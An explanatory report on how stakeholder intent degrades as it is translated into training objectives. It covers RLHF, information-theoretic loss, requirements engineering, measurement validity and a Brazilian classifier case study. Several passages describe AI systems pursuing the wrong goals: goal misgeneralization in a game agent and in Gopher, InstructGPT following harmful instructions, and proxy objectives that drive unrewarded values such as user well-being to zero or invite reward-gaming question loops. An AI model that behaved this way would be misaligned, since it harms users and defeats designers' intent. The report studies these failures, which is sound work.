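# How Stakeholder Intent Is Lost When Engineers Turn It into Training Objectives

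## The steps between a request and a trained model

In machine learning, engineers build software by training it instead of writing out its rules. A model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, and a training program gradually changes them to raise or lower one quantity that the program can compute. That quantity, called the training objective, may be the average error of the model's predictions or a score (the reward) for how well the model did at some task.

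The people who ask for AI systems seldom think in terms of numbers to optimize. A sales manager wants to hire good staff. A policy team wants a chatbot that refuses to help burglars but still helps a tenant who is locked out. Stakeholder intent is what stakeholders want a system to do, including what they never say aloud. Stakeholders are the people who commission the system, advise on it or are affected by it. Before training can begin, someone has to turn their intent into a number. Usually several people do this in turn, each working from what the last one wrote. A translation step is any point at which someone restates the request in a form closer to the training objective.

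The usual order runs as follows, though small projects merge some of the stages.

| Stage | What it is | Who usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder intent | What people want the system to do, said or unsaid | Customers, domain experts, policy teams, users, people the system affects |
| Written request or policy | A project brief, or a behavior policy: a developer's written rules for how a model should respond to each kind of request | Project managers and business analysts; for a behavior policy, also safety, policy and legal staff |
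| Operational definition | Something that a stranger or a program could apply case by case: a target variable, an annotation guideline, a rubric or a reward function | Data scientists and machine-learning researchers |
| Labels or grades | Records of, or judgments on, single examples | Contract annotators, existing databases, other AI models |
| Training objective | A formula that turns the labels or grades into one quantity | Machine-learning engineers |
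| Trained model | Whatever behavior the training produced | The training program |

A target variable is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. An annotation guideline is the set of instructions for the people who label or rank training examples. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores separately, and a reward function is a formula that awards points for what a model does.

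Many people take part in the early stages. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large American e-commerce company, where project managers, business analysts and data scientists argued over what a model should predict. They describe the result of such arguments as a "negotiated translation", which depends on the participants' judgment and the available data and methods as well as the business goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar process for the company's own behavior policy. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments comment on it, and a broad group of them approves the changes. OpenAI also uses the word "translation" for much of this writing. The document describes the behavior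 the company wants but deliberately leaves out how engineers should produce it, so other people have to turn the description into training.

Later steps can also change earlier ones. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct target variables, reports that they switch to a different outcome when they find that data for their first choice are missing. This slightly changes what the project is about, and the person who requested it may not find out.

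### How training uses the objective

The simplest arrangement is supervised prediction. An engineer gathers past cases, each with some facts and a recorded answer. The model guesses the answer from the facts, and the program measures the error and adjusts the model to reduce it. The choice that matters most to stakeholders comes earlier, when someone decides which recorded answer to use. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff. The employer may have personable people in mind, but personability is hard to define or measure, so the hiring problem becomes one of predicting an applicant's sales. Sales figures are then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. A low prediction error would show that the model predicts sales well, but not that sales were the right thing to predict, because the test cases use the same kind of recorded answer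 as the training cases.

Reinforcement learning does without recorded answers. The model acts, its surroundings change, and a reward function returns a number; over many trials, training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ (in this field, the rule by which a model picks its actions) that maximizes

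$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

Here $R(s_h, a_h)$ is the reward for taking action $a_h$ in situation $s_h$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, lets later rewards count for less. $R$ has to capture everything the stakeholders wanted. To show how hard this is, Kaufmann and colleagues ask what $R$ would be for a household robot or a car in city traffic. Even when a designer can define success, the model may succeed too rarely to learn from it. Designers then add rewards for behavior that usually accompanies success, but the model may earn those rewards without succeeding.

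Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the hand-written formula with people's judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained another model, called the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. Finally, the reward model scored the language model's answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise those scores. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from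 the version that had imitated the contractors.

The reward model turns choices into numbers by a simple rule. If it gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_2 - r_1)}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices. It uses only the choices, so a contractor's reasons are lost unless they show in the pattern of choices. Other people had written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a contractor thought a user wanted could differ from what the user wanted.

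RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions up to September 2026) places it between imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. Developers also use language models to do some of the judging by applying written rules. The reward in RLHF is still, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

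### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells home routers wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and its support team asks for "clear" answers. The team wants customers to be able to follow the steps and to know beforehand if a step will cause them trouble, but the brief contains only the word "clear". The researcher who writes the annotation guideline can't use that word because two labelers would interpret it differently, so the researcher instead tells labelers to prefer the shorter answer if both are correct.

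A labeler then compares two answers to the question of how to reset the router. Both give the right steps, but only one warns that a reset erases the password and all saved settings. The labeler picks the answer without the warning, as the guideline requires, and does the same with hundreds of similar pairs. The reward model learns to score that answer two points higher, which means it predicts that labelers will choose it 88% of the time, about as often as they do. Reinforcement learning then moves the chatbot toward answers without warnings.

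The project passes all its internal checks. Labelers agree with one another, the reward model predicts their choices, and the chatbot's scores rise. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a paper on the diffusion models behind many image generators, makes the general point that the gap between people's needs and a computed objective is separate from the reward model's prediction error. A reward model can accurately predict a target that leaves out part of what the user needs.

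Something similar seems to have happened with InstructGPT, which sometimes hedged when it could have given a plain answer. When a user asked what a cannonball does to a pumpkin at high speed, it listed unpredictable factors instead of saying that the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may therefore have tended to favor answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

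### Three failures that look alike

The customer who loses a router password knows only that the chatbot gave a bad answer. That answer could have at least three different causes, which require different fixes.

The support team may have wanted the wrong thing. Suppose its managers counted how many customers it handled per hour, and the team really did want short answers above all else. The guideline then stated the team's intent accurately, and rewriting it would fix nothing. Passi and Barocas discuss a real practice of this sort, "financial-aid leveraging", in which American universities predict how large a discount will sway each applicant. In one account they quote, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one needy student, splits it among four wealthier students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and comes out $240,000 ahead over four years. A model that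 predicts these responses well does what the university wanted, so the objection is to the university's goal.

Poorer applicants did not want this, and they are stakeholders too if the word covers everyone a system affects. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that write software, uses the word more narrowly, for the people with authority to judge a system's behavior and settle its tradeoffs. Whether a problem comes from what stakeholders wanted or from how engineers translated it therefore depends on who counts as a stakeholder.

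Alternatively, the objective may have been right but the model learned something else, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still went to the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced a similar effect in a language model, Gopher, with a prompt containing ten arithmetic examples. Each example had exactly two unknown quantities, which the model was supposed to ask for before answering. Gopher handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it first asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues use the term only for models that remain competent. An agent that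 just gets stuck when they turn its view upside down doesn't qualify, because it isn't pursuing any goal. The router chatbot would be an example of goal misgeneralization if labelers had always preferred answers with warnings, but the model had learned to warn only about electricity because every warning in its training data was about electricity.

The rest of this report covers the remaining possibility, that the stakeholders wanted something reasonable and somebody changed it while restating it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* calls the difference between intent and stated requirements the "requirement gap" and traces it to omission, ambiguity, conflict, or change, as when new regulations make a once adequate requirement inadequate.

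In principle, engineers can tell these histories apart by scoring the bad answer with the training objective. If the score is low, the objective discouraged the answer and the model learned the wrong lesson. If the score is high, they can show the stakeholders the guideline and the answer it favors. If the stakeholders are content with both, they wanted this answer. If they object, their request was changed on its way to becoming the objective. Safety engineers divide the work similarly. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, distinguishes validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society, from verification, which checks whether the finished system meets the specification. Verification can expose a model that learned the wrong lesson, but it cannot detect an altered request because it uses the altered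 version as its standard.

In real systems, it is harder to tell whether the developer specified the goal badly or the model generalized badly. InstructGPT followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Shah and colleagues list this as a case of goal misgeneralization, because OpenAI intended a helpful, truthful and harmless model and got one that was informative even when harmful. But Ouyang and colleagues report that they put helpfulness to the user first during training. They asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, as "what we really care about", only for the final evaluations. This suggests that the intent had already changed before the model learned anything. Both explanations may hold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a developer can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can then generalize badly as well.

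RLHF makes this distinction even harder to draw, because its objective is itself a trained model. A reward model can learn the wrong pattern from the labelers' choices, much as the game agent did with the coin, and the chatbot can then learn the reward model's mistake perfectly. For the stakeholders, this still counts as a change made in translation, because the chatbot did well on an objective that no longer matched their request.

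Some mismatch between intent and objective is probably unavoidable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls it inevitable because learning needs an explicit mathematical function, and no such function fully captures a developer's goal. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a mismatch alone does not establish a defect, which depends on whether optimizing the written criterion can select behavior that violates what people required. Suppose developers want a chatbot to give clear answers and train it to prefer shorter ones. The difference is harmless when a customer asks about opening hours, since the shortest correct answer is also clear. It does damage when the shortest correct answer omits a warning, and training will push the chatbot toward such omissions because they raise the score.

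## What it means for information to be lost, and how to measure it

The router company's brief did not mention warnings, so the researcher who wrote the annotation guideline could not tell from it that the support team wanted them. Later steps cannot repair such an omission, in a sense made exact by information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information of $X$ and $Y$, written $I(X;Y)$, is the number of bits of uncertainty about $X$ that learning $Y$ removes on average. It is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated.

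Let $X$ be what the stakeholders want, $Y$ the written request, and $Z$ the labels that people produce from the request. If the labelers work from $Y$ alone, with no other source of information about $X$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

This theorem is called the data-processing inequality. The labels can't contain more information about the stakeholders' intent than the request did, however skilled the labelers are. The same holds for a reward model trained on the labels, and for every later step that uses only the output of the previous step.

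### The router brief in bits

Suppose the support team has three preferences: whether answers should be short, whether they should use technical terms, and whether they should warn of trouble. Each is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. That makes eight possible intents, so identifying one takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The brief states the preferences on length and technical terms but leaves out warnings. Its reader can narrow the eight possibilities to two, so the brief carries 2 bits.

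A labeler now compares two answers that differ only in length, then two that differ only in technical terms. Each choice should show which way the team leans, but the labeler gets each one wrong 10% of the time. A choice with error rate $p$ carries $1 - H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(0.1)$ is about 0.47, so each choice carries 0.53 bits and the pair carries about 1.06 bits. An error rate of one in ten loses nearly half the information because nobody knows which choices are wrong.

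Hiring three labelers and taking the majority vote raises the total to about 1.63 bits, because the majority is wrong only if at least two labelers err, which happens 2.8% of the time. Taking the majority is itself a translation step that loses a little information, since it discards whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Keeping the tallies would preserve about 1.72 bits. More labelers would bring the total closer to the maximum of 2 bits, but only if they make their mistakes independently. If all three misread the guideline in the same way, their labels carry no more information than one person's.

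The engineers cannot find out whether the team wants warnings by adding more labelers, but they can by asking the team one question. An accurate answer adds the missing bit and brings the total to 2.63 bits. The inequality allows this because the engineers are no longer working from the brief alone.

The example assumes even odds, which real requests seldom have. If 95% of support teams want warnings, the omitted preference carried only about 0.29 bits, and an engineer who assumes that this team wants them will usually be right. This is why people leave obvious things unsaid. The result is a tacit requirement, an unwritten condition that the system must meet to be accepted. It does harm when it isn't obvious to the person doing the next step.

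Nobody can calculate these figures for a real project, since no one has a list of everything a stakeholder might want, with probabilities attached. The inequality holds whatever the figures are. Even exact figures would measure only how much of the intent someone could recover from the labels. They wouldn't reflect how much each preference matters, so a preference about technical terms would count as much as one about warnings that save customers' passwords. They also wouldn't show whether the labels were correct. Labels that were wrong every time would still carry the full 2 bits, because anyone who knew they were wrong could reverse them, but a model trained on them would do the opposite of what the team wanted.

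### When a correct specification fails

Requirements engineering, the study of how to establish what a software system should do, has a test for this. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published it in 1997 in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". As Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes them, requirements work is complete only when there is a proof that

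$$K, S \vdash R$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $K$ and $S$. $R$ is the set of requirements, the things customers want to be true of the world. $S$ is the specification, which describes what the machine must do in terms of things it can sense or control. $K$ is domain knowledge, the facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. Customers must have confirmed that $R$ covers everything they want. $K$ and $S$ must also be consistent, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

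$K$ is necessary because machines can rarely sense what customers care about. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a door that should admit only authorized people. A computer cannot sense authorization, but it can check a password, so the specification tells it to unlock the door for a valid one. The requirement then follows only if authorized people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true in an office, but in a care home whose residents share passwords because they can't remember them, the door is not secure even though the same software works as specified.

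van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, works through a longer case, an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot observe what the driver wants, but it does receive a reading of engine speed. The specification therefore tells it to release the brake when the reading goes up. Several assumptions connect this to the requirement:

- The reading goes up exactly when the engine speeds up.
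- The engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator.
- The driver presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to start.
- The brake releases exactly when the controller signals it to.

If all four hold, a controller that meets its specification also meets the requirement. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioner comes on, so on a hot day the brake could release although nobody has touched the pedal. A programmer who searched the code for a bug would find none. The engineers would have to change the design, for instance by giving the driver a button. Van Lamsweerde also mentions a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw. It may have resulted from a similar assumption, that a plane's wheels turn exactly when it is moving along the runway, whereas they may not turn if the plane is sliding on water.

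A training objective can serve as $S$. In the router project, $S$ was to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, and $R$ was that customers could follow the steps and would know about any trouble beforehand. Expecting $S$ to achieve $R$ meant assuming that the shortest correct answer always includes what the customer needs to know. Nobody wrote that assumption down, and it is false for resets.

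The way projects divide their work makes such assumptions hard to catch. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a specification as containing enough for an implementer to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. A labeler can likewise apply a guideline without having used a router, but is then unlikely to notice if the guideline rests on a false assumption about routers.

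The test is harder to apply to machine learning than to handbrakes. A formal proof about "clear" answers requires a definition of "clear", and a trained model may fail to do what its objective rewards. The test is also pass or fail, so, as Jureta points out, it gives no way to choose among specifications that all pass. A support team presumably wants the clearest answers it can get.

### Whether a measurement captures the concept

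Clarity is what social scientists call a construct, an abstraction that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' methods for checking such inferences to computing. It distinguishes construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the intended concept, from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results each time.

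Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in students' test scores as a proxy for teacher quality. One of these models gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Such a swing suggests poor reliability. If random error caused it, averaging over more years would reduce it, as extra labelers did in the router example. But even a perfectly consistent score would omit any effects of good teaching that tests don't measure. Averaging can't recover those effects, just as extra labelers couldn't reveal the team's view on warnings.

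Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The examples below are theirs, and several use income as a stand-in for socioeconomic status.

| Aspect | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score that jumps from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | Income alone gives a wealthy artist with low earnings too low a status |
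| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures already known to be good? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something it shouldn't? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Measured height should give some idea of weight |
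| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about the concept? | People with lower status should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers narrow their lessons to what the tests cover |

The seven do not include the usual check in machine learning, which is how well a model predicts held-out examples. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, to be argued for with evidence. They also warn that agreement between two measures can mislead. Two tools that both use arrests as a proxy for crimes will probably agree, but both will miss crimes that led to no arrest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models that judge other models' outputs.

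### The cost of leaving something out

In the router example an omitted preference cost one bit, but bits are no guide to the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission becomes disastrous. Their model has the following assumptions:

- A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. $U$, the person's utility, measures how good a state of the world is overall.
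- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- A machine receives a proxy objective that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and it pushes that objective as high as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could move resources from it to an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

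They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero. The best balance is then 5 of each, for a total of 20. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The system raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, and the total falls to about 14.1.

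The loss is limited here because nothing can fall below zero, but the second theorem covers worse cases. Suppose that, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of feasible states with $U \ge u$ is compact for every $u$.) Then fully optimizing any objective that omits an attribute brings utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the condition holds, since each extra unit of revenue is worth less while the machine keeps sacrificing well-being to get it. By the same theorem, if the condition fails, a machine can push some incomplete objective to its limit without utility staying below a fixed level.

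The theorem describes behavior in the limit, and real training usually stops well short of that, partly because of penalties like InstructGPT's penalty on drift. In the content example, utility rises at first and falls only later, so moderate optimization of an incomplete objective can help. The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. But a router chatbot can often include a warning by adding one sentence, and the damage comes from an objective that penalizes that sentence.

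Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that revising the objective repeatedly can prevent the loss. At each revision, the person picks the attributes that matter most at the time. If the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision, every round is an improvement until the attributes that matter most are all equally pressing. If the machine might be wasteful, the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once, because it might sacrifice a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue.

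### What translation adds

The data-processing inequality limits how much of a request survives, but not what else gets into the objective. $H(Z|X)$ measures some of these additions as the uncertainty about the labels that remains when the stakeholders' intent is known perfectly. In the router example with one labeler, it is about 0.94 bits, all from the labeler's mistakes. But it misses additions that never vary. If every engineer prefers short answers out of habit, that preference adds zero bits, even if no stakeholder asked for it.

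*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple mathematical example in which a small addition to an objective does great harm. An agent has a goal that its designers want for its own sake, and an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching it. Reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designers' proxy objective also gives a small reward for the intermediate state. An agent that stays there earns $M/20$ on average, more than it would by going on to the goal and then waiting, so training on the proxy produces an agent that never pursues the goal.

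The router researchers could make this mistake with good intentions. Good answers often begin with a question about which router model the customer owns, so the researchers might award a few points for asking. If the points are available at every turn, a chatbot could score well by asking one question after another, even though the objective still contains everything in the brief.

### If the stakeholders had no fixed intent

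There is good reason to doubt that the intent $X$ always exists before anyone starts to translate it, although we have assumed so until now. Easterbrook observes that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things for it to do. The negotiated translation that Passi and Barocas describe can also change the objective itself. *Measurement as Bricolage* criticizes recent work on measuring AI systems for assuming that people move in an orderly way from concept to measure, and reports that data scientists who improvise with the data at hand sometimes find good solutions that a plan would have missed. If the intent forms during the work, there is no original message, and $I(X;Z)$ has no definite value at the start.

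Stakeholders may also disagree, in which case there are several intents and no single $X$. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that no such tool can be fair in both senses when the groups' rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a dispute about values, which the mathematics hides from the people affected. They require whoever measures a concept to make clear which understanding of it they chose, but they do not require everyone to agree on one first. Construct validity therefore handles unsettled intent better than the other tools. Zave and Jackson's condition needs a complete list of what the customer wants, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell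 leave uncertain preferences and groups with differing preferences to future work.

Despite the objection, the inequality still applies to everything that people derive from a written behavior policy alone, because the text is fixed, whatever its authors were thinking. To measure the loss in practice, someone who has seen only the annotation guideline can try to answer questions that the policy settles. Each question they can't answer identifies a distinction that the rewriting dropped.

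Comparing the finished system with what stakeholders want at the end is trickier. By then they have seen prototypes, so their wishes depend partly on what the engineers built. The match may improve because stakeholders have come to want what was on offer, even if the engineers have learned nothing. Mutual information is the same in either direction, so it can't distinguish this from engineers learning what stakeholders want. A record of who changed the request, and whether the stakeholders knew, would help tell the two apart.

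*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to a business contract. Parties who expect to learn more later often sign an incomplete contract on purpose and plan to renegotiate it. On this view, a gap in the first version of an objective is acceptable if the stakeholders get a chance to fill it. If the router team sees both answers about resetting and decides it prefers the short one, it has changed its mind, and nothing has been lost. But if nobody shows the team those answers, the labelers' guideline determines the choice without the team's input.

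## What stakeholders ask for and what gets written down

The first step is to turn what a person said, or a goal that a government or company announced, into a written requirement. This step is hard to study because conversations leave few records, and people remember them differently once they know how a project turned out. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied an unusually good case, a machine-learning project in Brazil. They reconstructed 15 months of the project, from January 2025 to March 2026, and worked out what the system had to do and how much of that was written down.

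### A classifier for Brazil's citizen proposals

Brazil's federal government has a website where citizens propose policies. It has received more than 60,000 proposals since 2023, including 8,254 in one planning exercise. Officials have to sort the proposals, report on them and reply, but there are too many for them to read. The project was to build a classifier, a program that assigns each proposal a theme, so that officials could organize the proposals and the site could recommend them to citizens.

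A national body for social participation owned the website and commissioned work on it. A delivery team, funded through an agreement between public institutions, did the work. The team had product staff, data engineers, moderators trained in politics and law, and a group of data scientists. A state-owned company hosted the servers and the data.

The government had broad goals, such as getting citizens more engaged, but it never asked for AI. The delivery team offered AI as a way to serve those goals. The director of the body that owned the site told Ferreira and colleagues that AI "does not enter at the level of political definition" and that the body "just gave the OK". The delivery team therefore wrote most of the requirements it would have to meet. The researchers traced each requirement to the earliest file that stated it, and in every case the author was a technical member of that team.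 They had no files from the government's side, which must explain part of this result.

The researchers had all 43 items the delivery team had produced for the classifier: 10 entries from its task tracker, 15 saved code changes, 6 notebooks (documents that mix code with notes and results), 5 presentations and 7 sets of meeting notes. They also interviewed six people, including the director, and asked them to confirm or correct the reconstruction. They defined a requirement as any condition the system had to meet before people would accept, integrate or use it. They called a requirement or criterion "formalized" only if a tracker entry or meeting note stated it explicitly.

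| Kind | What it covers | Found in the files | Formalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements | What the system must do | 21 | 13 |
| Non-functional requirements | Qualities it must have, such as traceability | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance criteria | When to accept an output or a piece of work | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criteria | How to assess the system | 22 | 6 |
| Success criteria | What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
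| Total | | 95 | 38 |

The team wrote down most of what the program had to do and about a quarter of how to assess it, but nothing about what would make it worth having. The interviews added 21 requirements and criteria that weren't in the files, and counting those lowers the formalized share from 40% to about a third.

The most serious gap was that the request to classify proposals by theme didn't define the themes. At first the data scientists used topic modeling, which groups similar texts without needing a list of categories. The project also needed a dictionary of categories, which passed between the requesting body, the delivery team and the moderators. The delivery coordinator recalled that when the dictionary seemed nearly finished, the response was "that's not at all what I want, from a business point of view." The coordinator also said that the domain side had been slow to supply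 a reference of its own. The people involved disagreed about what the categories were for, and it wasn't clear who had the authority to decide.

The dispute ended with the choice of an official taxonomy, the Controlled Vocabulary of Electronic Government, which lists subjects used across the federal administration. The director considered it merely "the best parameterized one available at that moment". Others on the project liked it because it covered every agency, because officials knew its terms, or because it gave them a respectable answer when asked where the themes came from. None of these is a reason to think that it suits what citizens write, and the director called it "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen".

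The taxonomy also helped move the team from topic modeling to supervised prediction, because with fixed categories people could label example proposals and the team could score a model against the labels. The model therefore learned to predict the categories of a taxonomy that people had chosen largely for its legitimacy.

The government also did not want to tie the site to a "ready-made market solution", because it valued open knowledge and control over its own data. That favored a small model trained in-house. The team developed the model on laboratory computers with graphics processors, but the servers that would run it had none, so it had to work on ordinary processors. An engineer who knew only that last requirement could meet it with a commercial product, which the government wanted to avoid.

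People on the project even remembered differently how many themes a proposal could have. The director said that almost every proposal involves several policies. A software engineer recalled that the team had allowed two categories for simplicity, although a proposal might belong to three or four. A data engineer said the product staff expected three categories, each with a score, but received one category with three scores. When the interviewer showed the director a table of results, the director asked, "But do they only accept one tag?" These recollections may concern different versions, but the files contain no evidence of a version that gave a proposal several themes.

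The mix-up over scores was the easier kind of mistake to find, because if one program needs three categories and gets one, somebody will notice when they try to connect the two programs. A theme that makes sense to officials but not to citizens produces no error message, so someone has to ask the citizens, and no interviewee reported that anyone had.

The project also had no agreed standard for accepting the results. One of the political scientists expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that the team had never defined one. Domain experts who looked at a sample thought the classification was "still very far off", but didn't say how accurate it needed to be. In a related project on climate policy, a ministry liked the themes produced by a prototype that used commercial AI services, and the in-house models then had to match that quality. Only one person reported this episode. Ferreira and colleagues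 found no evaluation of whether the classifier was useful to officials or citizens, and no evidence that it ever ran on the live site, so it is unknown how much damage the missing requirements did.

The study covers a single case. Its first author, who conducted all six interviews and did most of the analysis, had worked on the AI team as an engineer since January 2025, so colleagues may have softened their criticism. A second author reviewed the coding of the interviews and raised 41 points, 19 of which led to changes. The total of 95 depends on how the researchers divided up the material, and outsiders can't check it because the files are confidential. The files still have an advantage over interviews because people wrote them during the work, before they knew how it would end.

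### Tacit and emergent requirements

Someone knows some of the unwritten conditions from the start. For example, the Brazilian government disliked commercial products, and the director readily said so in an interview. A data scientist could have recorded this condition by asking the right question at the outset.

Other conditions, which researchers call emergent requirements, form only when people see what a system produces or try to connect it to something else. When the Brazilian team saw the themes that topic modeling had generated, it realized that the themes could impose "a very large cognitive load" on the officials who had to use them, which strengthened the case for stable, understandable categories. Asking officials beforehand whether they objected to such themes would probably have achieved little, because nobody had seen any.

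Only tacit requirements can be lost in the hand-off, because emergent ones don't exist yet when someone writes the request. The project still needs a way to add emergent requirements later, and a team that stops collecting requirements when training begins will miss them.

In practice it is hard to tell the two apart. The director's question about the single tag looks like a new requirement prompted by a table of results, but the table may only have revived an old expectation, since the director also said that people on the project had discussed multiple tags before. The interviewer, who had chosen the table, may also have influenced the director's reaction. Ferreira and colleagues add that some late changes corrected defects or decisions that nobody had thought through, and they don't count those as emergent.

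Basing requirements on outputs is also risky, because a single prototype can set the standard for everything that follows. The ministry that approved the climate themes was judging only one set, and it had not said what it would have wanted if it had seen five sets.

### Interviews and surveys on other projects

Most other research on this hand-off relies on what practitioners remember and are willing to say, though it covers far more organizations than the Brazilian study.

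Nahar and Lewis (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people at 28 organizations, about half of them machine-learning specialists. Thirteen organizations built a model first and then designed a product around it, thirteen started with a product and added a model, and two worked on both in parallel. The order affected who wrote the requirements. When the model came first, its abilities usually shaped what the product was supposed to do.

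Even when projects started from the product, people often failed to turn its requirements into requirements for the model. One team was never told clearly what range of cases its model should handle, so it could not decide which data were relevant. Model builders often tried to guess the intentions behind a sparse request while knowing little about the product. Some went around the product team and talked to clients directly.

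The written requirements that model builders received were mostly for accuracy, along with rules on privacy and data security. Only two interviewees reported any fairness requirement, and nine said fairness was not a concern for them yet. Clients may have cared about fairness and somebody dropped it along the way, or they may never have brought it up. Nahar and Lewis interviewed no clients, so their study can't establish which happened. They sent a draft of their findings to the participants, and the ten who replied broadly agreed with it.

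*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey with 188 complete responses from practitioners in 25 countries, collected between January and April 2022. Asked who dealt with requirements in their organization, with more than one answer allowed, 56% named project leaders, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and only 11% requirements engineers. So in many projects, the person who interprets the request also builds the model, which saves a hand-off but removes someone who might have questioned the interpretation.

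Notebooks were the most common place to record requirements, at 37%, just ahead of user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants to do) at 36%. Another 17% said their projects did not document requirements at all. This is much lower than the 60% of items that went unformalized in Brazil, but the survey asked whether projects documented requirements in any form, whereas the Brazilian study checked each item and did not count a notebook as formal documentation. A project that documents some requirements can still leave out most of them.

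The respondents considered managing customers' expectations the hardest part of defining requirements (67%), followed by aligning requirements with the available data (57%). Only 29% chose eliciting and analyzing requirements. So practitioners seem to worry more about customers who want too much than about failing to learn what customers want, although someone who has misunderstood a request may not know it.

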